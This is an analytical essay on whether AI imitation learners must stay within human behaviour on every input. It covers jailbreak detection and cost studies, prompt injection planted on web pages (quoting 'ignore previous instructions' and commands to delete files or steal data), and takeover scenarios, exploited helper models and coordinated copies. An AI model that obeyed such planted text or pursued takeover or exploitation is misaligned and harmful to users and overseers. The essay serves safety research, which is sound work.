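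Better detectors can catch some fluent attacks that whole-prompt perplexity misses. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, collected 1,012 attacks made by five search methods, most of which aim for readable text. For each of six open chat models, they paired the attacks with an equal number of harmless prompts, chosen to have the same spread of perplexity as the fluent attacks. This deliberately made whole-prompt perplexity useless for detection, with an AUC of 0.46 to 0.51. The best windowed filter for each model still reached 0.77 to 0.91, so many of these suffixes contain local oddities that an average over the whole prompt hides.

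Their own detector follows the model's uncertainty about the next token as it reads the prompt. At each token it computes the entropy

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p(v \mid x_{1:t-1}) \log p(v \mid x_{1:t-1}),$$

which is high when many continuations seem plausible. The detector compares this with the typical entropy of the developer's own fixed instructions and keeps a running total of the excess, which never falls below zero. A brief spike fades from the total, but a suffix that keeps the model unsure for many tokens pushes it over the threshold. Alshaalan and Rodrigues suggest that high entropy helps an attacker, who then has more plausible tokens to choose from.

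This method's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.91. It was higher than the best windowed filter's on four models, equal on one and lower on one. On Llama 2 7B, about a fifth of its alarms were for harmless prompts, in a test where half the prompts were attacks. That share would be much higher in normal use, where attacks are rare. Alshaalan and Rodrigues also warn that attackers may learn to build suffixes with smaller changes in entropy. The method looks for a point where the text changes character, and a prompt written by one person from start to finish may not have one.

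### How often current chatbots fail

Recent evaluations let testers use whatever works, so they don't give a separate figure for ordinary language. They do show that chatbots are far from a worst-case guarantee. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, its testers found ways past the safeguards of every system they examined. For some kinds of request, this took experts 40 times as much work on one model as on another released six months apart.

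In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) reports the institute's finding that breaking some models took ten minutes at first and seven hours six months later. Jailbreaks for requests about biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. More capable models were hardly any harder to break, and Davies attributes the gains in robustness to engineering work on safeguards.

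In 2026, FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on four leading models and estimated how much it would cost to find a reusable attack, meaning one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemistry. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost at $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The testers found no such attack on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimate that finding one with their tools would cost more than $14,000.

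These are large improvements for the best-defended models, and they matter for preventing misuse, but they are little evidence for a humanlike-text rule. FAR.AI describes the safeguards as a combination of refusal training, input and output filters, and monitors that read the model's reasoning. Much of this can respond to whether a request or an answer is dangerous, which a fluent attack can't easily disguise in both. The $14,000 price is also an estimate for one set of tools, and FAR.AI says that skilled attackers could often find many more attacks.

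### Text that looks ordinary to a reader but not to the model

The rule is also ambiguous, because people read letters and words while models receive tokens. A small change to the letters can replace a common token with several rare ones. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT-2's perplexity is 137 for "This film is good" and 237 for "This film is bad". Misspelling the first sentence as "This film is goodd" raises its perplexity to 1,045, although any reader would take it to mean the same thing.

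A developer who requires ordinary tokens will therefore reject a good deal of ordinary writing, including typing errors. Requiring only that a person could read the text would let unusual tokens through, including those in Puthumanaillam and colleagues' misspelt robot commands, such as "staove" for "stove". Readability is the relevant test for the human bound, because a person's response depends mostly on what the text means, but the model's errors may depend on the tokens.

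Developers can also clean up the input instead of refusing it. Jain and colleagues tried having a second language model paraphrase each request before the chatbot received it. They also tried retokenization, which splits the text into different tokens. A paraphrase should keep the meaning of a normal request but lose the exact sequence of tokens that a suffix depends on. The spelling checker in the robot experiments was a simpler version of this defence, and it partly worked. But a prompt that works through its meaning, such as a false story about why the user needs the information, should still work after a good paraphrase. Paraphrasing can also worsen the answers to normal requests.

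### What people would do with the same prompt

When a fluent prompt gets a chatbot to give harmful help, the chatbot may be doing what a person would do. People fall for plausible stories, and conversation can change their opinions. Suppose a false account of an emergency persuades 20% of a company's clerks to release a customer's records and persuades the model 60% of the time. The ratio of model to human probability is 3, compared with 900 in the earlier gibberish example. A model held to $k = 3$ stays within the human range on this prompt but still gives the attacker the records 60% of the time.

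When a base model complies with an adversarial prompt, its behaviour can be even closer to faithful imitation. Wolf and colleagues' prompts, for example, read like the work of a badly behaved author, so a filter that admits only humanlike text has no basis for blocking them.

Other fluent prompts would fool hardly anyone, such as the harmful requests in the past tense that Hu and colleagues describe. A clerk who refuses to explain how to make a poison would presumably also refuse to explain how people used to make it. If a model refuses the first request but answers the second, its response is outside the human range, even though both requests are ordinary English. The human bound concerns how people respond to a prompt, so a fluent prompt can still lead a model outside it.

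Restricting the input to readable text makes the bound easier to test, because people don't need special instructions for handling a meaningless string. An experimenter can give the prompt to trained support staff, under the same rules as the chatbot, and count how many comply. Neither the UK AI Security Institute nor FAR.AI reports having done this with the prompts that defeated the models, so we can't tell from their results which of the chatbots' weaknesses people share. The test would also have to include repeated attempts, because people grow suspicious over time, unlike a chatbot with no memory of earlier conversations.

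## Must the human bound hold for every input for imitators to be safe?

Chatbots still fail on readable prompts, and finite data can't prove that a flexible imitator stays within the human range on every input. Whether that makes imitators unsafe depends on what the failures can lead to. Cohen and Hutter's work supports the view that the worst outcomes require skill beyond the human level, which no prompt can supply. Other researchers reply that people will attack a widely used system, and that one successful attack may be enough. FAR.AI's analysis suggests that the answer depends on who searches for bad inputs and what resources the search takes.

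### Why a hostile prompt may not be enough

Cohen and Hutter consider a scenario from a 2022 story by Gwern Branwen, in which an imitator comes to treat its own recent output as the opening of a story about a superintelligent AI, predicts that the AI will wipe out humanity, and acts accordingly. Cohen and Hutter think this is unlikely by default, because the imitator has little reason to prefer that explanation of the text to the true one, that people on Earth wrote it. But they accept that someone could cause it deliberately, and mention ChaosGPT, an AI agent whose user told it to destroy humanity.

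They reply that the author whom the model imitates can describe a takeover that works in the story but doesn't know how to carry one out. They argue that the character would still not take over if the author wrote the story in a document connected to the internet, so that the character's actions took effect as the author typed them.

None of their six rebuttals covers an input found by search, but their reasoning also applies to part of that case. A model does not learn how to take over the world by failing to imitate people, and a random error is very unlikely to contain a plan that no person could write. On this view, an imitator can break the human bound on many inputs without threatening human survival, as long as its failures show no more than human skill.

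The argument relies more on the limits of human skill than on human decency. Nobody has ever had total control over humanity, so we don't know what people would do with it. Very few might accept extinction, as Cohen and Hutter say, but the rest could still oppress others a good deal. The argument also doesn't cover fraud or sabotage, which people already know how to commit.

### Why one failure may be too many

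*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes low-stakes situations, where no single action is catastrophic and developers can aim for good average performance, from high-stakes ones, where a single failure could be catastrophic and developers have to prevent the worst failures. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* describes the same danger as a model that does well on its training distribution but still behaves unacceptably on some input. It adopts the standard that a model should always behave acceptably, in addition to doing well on average.

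Large-scale use makes this standard hard to meet even without an attacker. If each request has an independent probability $p$ of causing a failure, the probability of at least one failure in $N$ requests is

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

If a model has a failure rate of one in a billion and receives a billion requests a day, the chance of at least one failure each day is about 63%. An attacker who has found a bad input can send it whenever a failure would do the most harm.

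OpenAI's *Trading inference time compute for adversarial robustness* (2025) quotes the security researcher Nicholas Carlini's summary of his field: "we wrote over 9,000 papers in ten years and got nowhere". In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, FAR.AI expects highly capable systems to attract attackers as well funded as nation states, who may use AI to automate their attacks.

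These points show that failures will happen, but a worst-case guarantee is necessary only if one of them could be catastrophic. A chatbot that writes one libellous sentence does far less harm than a failing agent that controls a power grid could do. FAR.AI itself says that an exploitable system with the right aims would not necessarily be dangerous, especially if it could repair its own weaknesses.

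### Who has a reason to look for bad inputs

In the same 2023 analysis, FAR.AI rated several ways of using other models to train or check a powerful main system. It rated each by how likely the main system is to exploit those models, given its ability and incentive to do so.

| Approach | Ability to exploit | Incentive to exploit | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
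| Scalable oversight, such as debate between AI systems | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Amplification of an imitator | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

FAR.AI gives imitation learning a low rating for incentive because training rewards only matching the demonstrations. In reinforcement learning, the main system gains directly from finding answers that the reward model wrongly approves. The nearest equivalent in imitation learning is overfitting to the demonstrations, which FAR.AI considers relatively harmless. The rating still includes some risk because an imitator might develop its own internal objective.

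FAR.AI calls these ratings subjective, and they don't measure how well a finished imitator would resist inputs chosen by a stranger. The incentives also depend on how the imitator is used. If it drafts letters, its own training doesn't reward finding bad inputs. If a developer uses the same imitator to score another model's answers, training that model becomes a search for the imitator's mistakes, and this case belongs in the first row of the table.

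Google's threat intelligence teams expect outside attackers to weigh costs against benefits. FAR.AI estimated that a reusable attack on the best-defended chatbots would cost more than \$14,000 to find. If each use earns \$10, the attacker needs more than 1,400 uses to recover that cost. A developer who follows this reasoning wants the human bound to hold on every input that somebody has the means and a motive to find. That set is much smaller than the set of all inputs, but it grows when attacks get cheaper or the system gains access to something valuable.

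### Copies that question one another

Amplification aims to take an imitator beyond human skill. It starts with an imitator of a careful person. The imitator breaks a hard question into smaller ones, sends these to copies of itself, which may divide them again, and combines their answers. Developers then train a new model to produce the whole group's answer directly, and repeat the process with copies of the new model. FAR.AI compares this to AlphaZero, in which search improves on the network's moves and the network then learns to make the improved moves without search.

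If amplification works, the group can answer questions that no single author could, so Cohen and Hutter's point about what authors know is no longer decisive. A copy has a reason to avoid questions that would make the other copies fail. But it is also highly capable of causing such a failure, because the copies share the same weaknesses and may know what they are.

FAR.AI worries that one bad answer could "infect" the rest of the question tree. Suppose the question is whether to sign a contract, and one copy of the model checks a clause written to mislead it. That copy reports that the clause voids the remaining clauses. The copy above it stops checking them, and the group recommends signing, even though every other copy may have reasoned well from what it received.

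Such errors have many chances to arise in a large tree. If each copy asks ten questions and the tree has four levels below the original question, it contains $1+10+100+1{,}000+10{,}000 = 11{,}111$ questions. If each answer independently has a one-in-a-million chance of being bad, the chance of at least one bad answer is about 1.1%. At one in 10,000, it is about 67%. Not every bad answer spreads, since the copy that receives it may notice something odd. But a vote among several copies won't catch a clause that fools all of them. If the corrupted answer becomes a training example, the error can pass into the next model.

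Christiano proposes keeping questions short to prevent this. In *Universality and security amplification*, he also hopes to build groups out of groups, each harder to attack than the last. This works only if every question below some basic level of complexity is safe and a group behaves well whenever all its members do. He says he still has to argue for both. Amplification therefore needs something close to a worst-case guarantee, though only for the questions the copies may ask.

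### Hostile instructions on the public web

Whether imitators need a worst-case guarantee depends partly on whether deployed systems meet adversarial inputs outside the laboratory. They do, though most of the ones researchers have found on the web are crude.

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of an October 2025 web archive for instructions aimed at AI systems. They looked for 3,963 known phrases, such as variations on "ignore previous instructions", across 1.2 billion web addresses, and also used two services that scan internet-connected machines. Many matches came from tutorials and news articles about such attacks, so they reviewed every match with a partly manual procedure. About half were real, leaving 15,387 planted instructions on 11,722 pages.

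Just 54 templates accounted for 95% of the instructions. The most common was an instruction for the AI system to return random numbers. About 4,000 of the instructions were meant to protect a site's content, 3,000 to identify AI visitors, and 1,500 to manipulate someone's reputation. The person who planted an instruction may therefore have had an innocent motive, but 99% of the instructions were meant to replace the system's task with another. About 70% were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display.

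Khodayari and colleagues then ran 5,200 trials on 13 models. The smaller models followed up to 8% of the instructions when they received the page as plain text. Compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input kept the page's structure, which helps a model tell a hidden comment from the main text. Even 1% may be far above the human rate, since a person paid to summarize a page would hardly ever obey a comment telling them to output random numbers. The models in such tests are usually chatbots rather than pure imitators, so the figures are better evidence about the inputs that deployed systems face than about imitation.

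In the web archive, about one page in 124,000 contained such an instruction. If a company's agents read 100 million randomly chosen pages a day, they would find the instruction on about 800 of them and, at a compliance rate of 1%, obey it about eight times. Real agents don't choose pages at random, and an attacker will try to put the instruction where a particular agent will look.

Google ran a similar search and found pranks, attempts to get AI assistants to recommend a business, and a page that sent AI readers to an endless stream of text. A few instructions were meant to steal data, and others were meant to make the assistant delete every file on the user's computer. Google judged these attacks unsophisticated and saw little sign that attackers had adopted the stronger methods researchers had published. But the number of malicious instructions rose by 32% between November 2025 and February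 2026, and Google expects further growth because agents are becoming more valuable targets and automation is making attacks cheaper. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, the security company Forcepoint also found live examples in a separate search of public websites.

Both large searches started from known phrases, so they would miss an optimized string of gibberish or an instruction with unusual wording. Google's archive also leaves out most social media. Records from deployed agents would be better evidence. Companies could count how often their agents encounter planted instructions of any kind, how often the agents follow them, and how many of the instructions show signs of having been produced by automated search.

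### Can a prompt add skill?

Cohen and Hutter's reply assumes that a prompt can't make an imitator more skilled than the people it learned from. An attacker who types out a complete plan gains nothing, because they already had the plan. Any new skill has to come from the model's parameters or from the attacker's search.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that developers train language models on almost all sources of written text rather than on one person's writing. An imitator could therefore plan with broader knowledge than any one human has, then use tools and fast search to carry out the plan more quickly than people could. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) held that even a perfect imitator performs only as well as its source, and that gains over people usually come from carrying out human actions faster and with fewer lapses. The two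 papers disagree less than they seem to, because the combined knowledge of millions of authors is already broader than any one person's.

An attacker might also prompt for an author more skilled than any in the data. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), there is no reason to expect pure imitation to exceed the skill of the people imitated, but a model that predicts what people would write could do so, because a prompt can describe circumstances in which more skilled people exist. For example, an attacker might write the opening of a research article dated 2060. If the model treats the article as fiction by someone writing today, Cohen and Hutter's reply applies. If it treats the date as genuine, it has to predict what a future scientist would know, though *Conditioning Predictive Models* argues that even then the output can't exceed what some conceivable human could produce.

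An attacker's search can add skill wherever success is easy to check. Suppose an imitator of programmers writes a working attack on some software once in a million attempts. Someone who can test every attempt will need about a million to find one that works, and searching over prompts may find one sooner. The resulting program may be better than anything the programmers in the data could write reliably. This method wouldn't help anyone take over the world, because nobody can try a million plans and keep the one that succeeded.

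Optimized suffixes and robot patches misdirect or disrupt skills a model already has. When Yin and colleagues got a cloned policy to push a block to places it couldn't reach by itself, the operators supplied the missing skill by watching and correcting its course. These attacks fit Cohen and Hutter's view, but their designers were not trying to make the models more capable.

Researchers could test this directly with a chess imitator. They could train it only on games by players below a certain rating, search for the prompt that makes it play best, and then measure its strength in new games. The prompt would have to leave out advice on the positions, so that any improvement came from the model. If the best prompt made the imitator much stronger than every player in its data, Cohen and Hutter's reply would be much weaker. If it only raised the imitator to the level of the best players in the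 data, the reply would gain support, at least for skills like chess.

### A planner that is only roughly human

In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, Krueger describes how an imitator could become dangerous without an attacker. Human decisions involve planning, so a flexible model that imitates them well should come to approximate the planning process behind them. It is unlikely to learn that process exactly, and it might learn to plan as people do but without some of their limits, such as the limit on how far ahead they look. For example, if a person would plan for the next few months, the imitator might plan for decades and seek resources that the person would not have bothered to acquire.

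Krueger was quite uncertain how much this matters, partly because small mistakes in imitation may be harmless and developers could choose a type of model that is unlikely to learn planning. He also noted that people may base decisions on information the model lacks, in which case what the model learns could look very different from human planning.

Cohen and Hutter rebut a sharper version of the worry, that a learner favouring simple explanations may settle on "achieve the goal in the best possible way" because it is a simpler idea than "achieve the goal as a human would". They argue that the best possible way would often involve taking control of the world to ensure success, and that no recorded human action looks like that. The learner also has to explain all of its data, and a model in which people act like people in most situations but like perfect planners in a few would be needlessly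 complicated. If the learner's explanation is only slightly wrong, and a small change would make it fit the data better, they expect an advanced learner to make that change.

This is a good reply for situations that the data cover. Suppose a person looks ten steps ahead and the imitator looks a thousand. They will choose the same action whenever nothing important depends on what happens after the tenth step. But people constantly pass up chances that a longer plan would exploit, so the imitator would make many wrong predictions and training would correct it. An early or badly trained imitator might have learned to plan but not yet learned the human limits on planning. In a well-trained imitator, the difference could persist mainly in situations that are rare in the data.

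Attackers look for failures in those situations, so adversarial inputs make a non-human planner more likely to surface if the imitator contains one, but they don't make training more likely to produce one. Cohen and Hutter also doubt that a hidden planner with its own goals could survive training. Its only useful job would be to approve the output of the part that imitates people. A fixed rule could do that just as well, so training would put the planner's parameters to other uses. They admit that this argument isn't decisive, because it depends on the model's architecture. It also applies less well to Krueger's worry, because the planning he describes helps the imitator predict people, so training would tend to preserve it.

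A frozen robot arm or a page of nonsense shows that imitation has failed, but not that the model has a plan. To support Krueger, a search would have to find inputs that make a pure imitator pursue one goal over many steps and work around obstacles, more persistently than people do in the same situation. Repeated searches that found only confused behaviour would count against him, though less strongly, because a search can miss rare inputs.

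### Human-level harm from many copies

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests that an imitator might surpass human capabilities through self-replication alone. Even if each copy is no more skilled than a person, a million copies can do things that one person can't.

The human bound limits what each copy does, but the total harm can grow with the number of copies. Suppose a forged letter fools 30% of people. In an office of ten clerks, it might fool three before somebody raises the alarm. If an attacker sends it simultaneously to 100,000 copies of a model that imitates those clerks perfectly, it will fool about 30,000 of them. The total harm may be greater than any letter has caused before, even though no copy has done anything that a clerk would not do and the ratio of model to human probability is 1.

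A hundred thousand real clerks would differ in experience, read the letter at different times and warn one another. A test that gives each person the letter separately leaves out this protection, so an imitator can match people perfectly in the test and still be less safe than a workforce.

Cohen and Hutter compare an imitator with individual humans, none of whom has ever taken over the world. But a million copies working together should be compared with a million people working together. No army or government has gained total control over humanity either, but some have come much closer than any individual and have killed millions of people. The historical premise therefore still holds for groups, but with a smaller margin of safety.

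The safety of imitators depends heavily on whether copies can coordinate. Faithful imitations of people might quarrel and misunderstand one another as people do, but a single adversarial message might set them all to the same task. Researchers could give equally large groups of people and copies the same shared work, plant the same message in both, and measure how far it spreads and how much damage it causes. Both groups should be able to talk among themselves, since members of a workforce protect it partly by warning each other.

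### Whether anyone can notice and undo the failure

*Low stakes alignment* sets out conditions under which a worst-case guarantee would be unnecessary. The stakes of any single decision must be small, and people must be able to keep collecting data and retraining the system so that its behaviour changes before anything irreversible happens. It must also be impossible for any AI system to quickly corrupt the training process or seize resources from people. Under these conditions, developers can train on the decisions that come up instead of predicting every difficult one in advance, and good average performance is enough.

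The total damage from a repeated attack depends on how long the correction takes. If an attack succeeds with probability $p$, each success costs $L$, and the attacker makes $r$ attempts per hour, the expected loss over $T$ hours is

$$p\,r\,T\,L.$$

Suppose an attack makes a customer-service imitator pay a false refund of \$100 in 90% of attempts, and the attacker sends 1,000 requests an hour. A company that stops the attack within an hour loses about \$90,000. If nobody notices for 30 days, the company loses about \$65 million. Limiting refunds to 50 an hour would cut the 30-day loss to at most \$3.6 million without making the model more robust.

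Developers therefore decide some of the stakes when they choose what a system may do. An imitator that drafts payments for a person to approve can have many bad inputs without causing a disaster. The same imitator needs much stronger protection if it can send the money irrevocably. A company can reverse a refund, but some harms, such as the theft of a password or trade secret, can't be undone however quickly people notice them.

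Correcting a failure can also be harder than noticing it. KataGo's developer trained it on known attacks, and new adversaries still beat it. FAR.AI suggests that systems might learn to resist attacks while in use, which may be easier than making them robust in advance. But an attacker who knows that the system learns from its inputs can try to corrupt what it learns. FAR.AI also warns that a main system in training may exploit a helper faster than people can supply corrections. Partly for these reasons, FAR.AI most favours methods that would keep AI systems safe even when some of the models they rely on are vulnerable.

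Companies that run agents could provide much of the missing evidence by publishing how long each successful attack went unnoticed, how long a correction took to take effect, how long the correction held against new attacks, and how much of the damage they reversed. Short delays and mostly reversible damage would support relying on average performance for that kind of work. A single large, irreversible loss would be strong evidence against it, even if the company had handled thousands of smaller attacks well.
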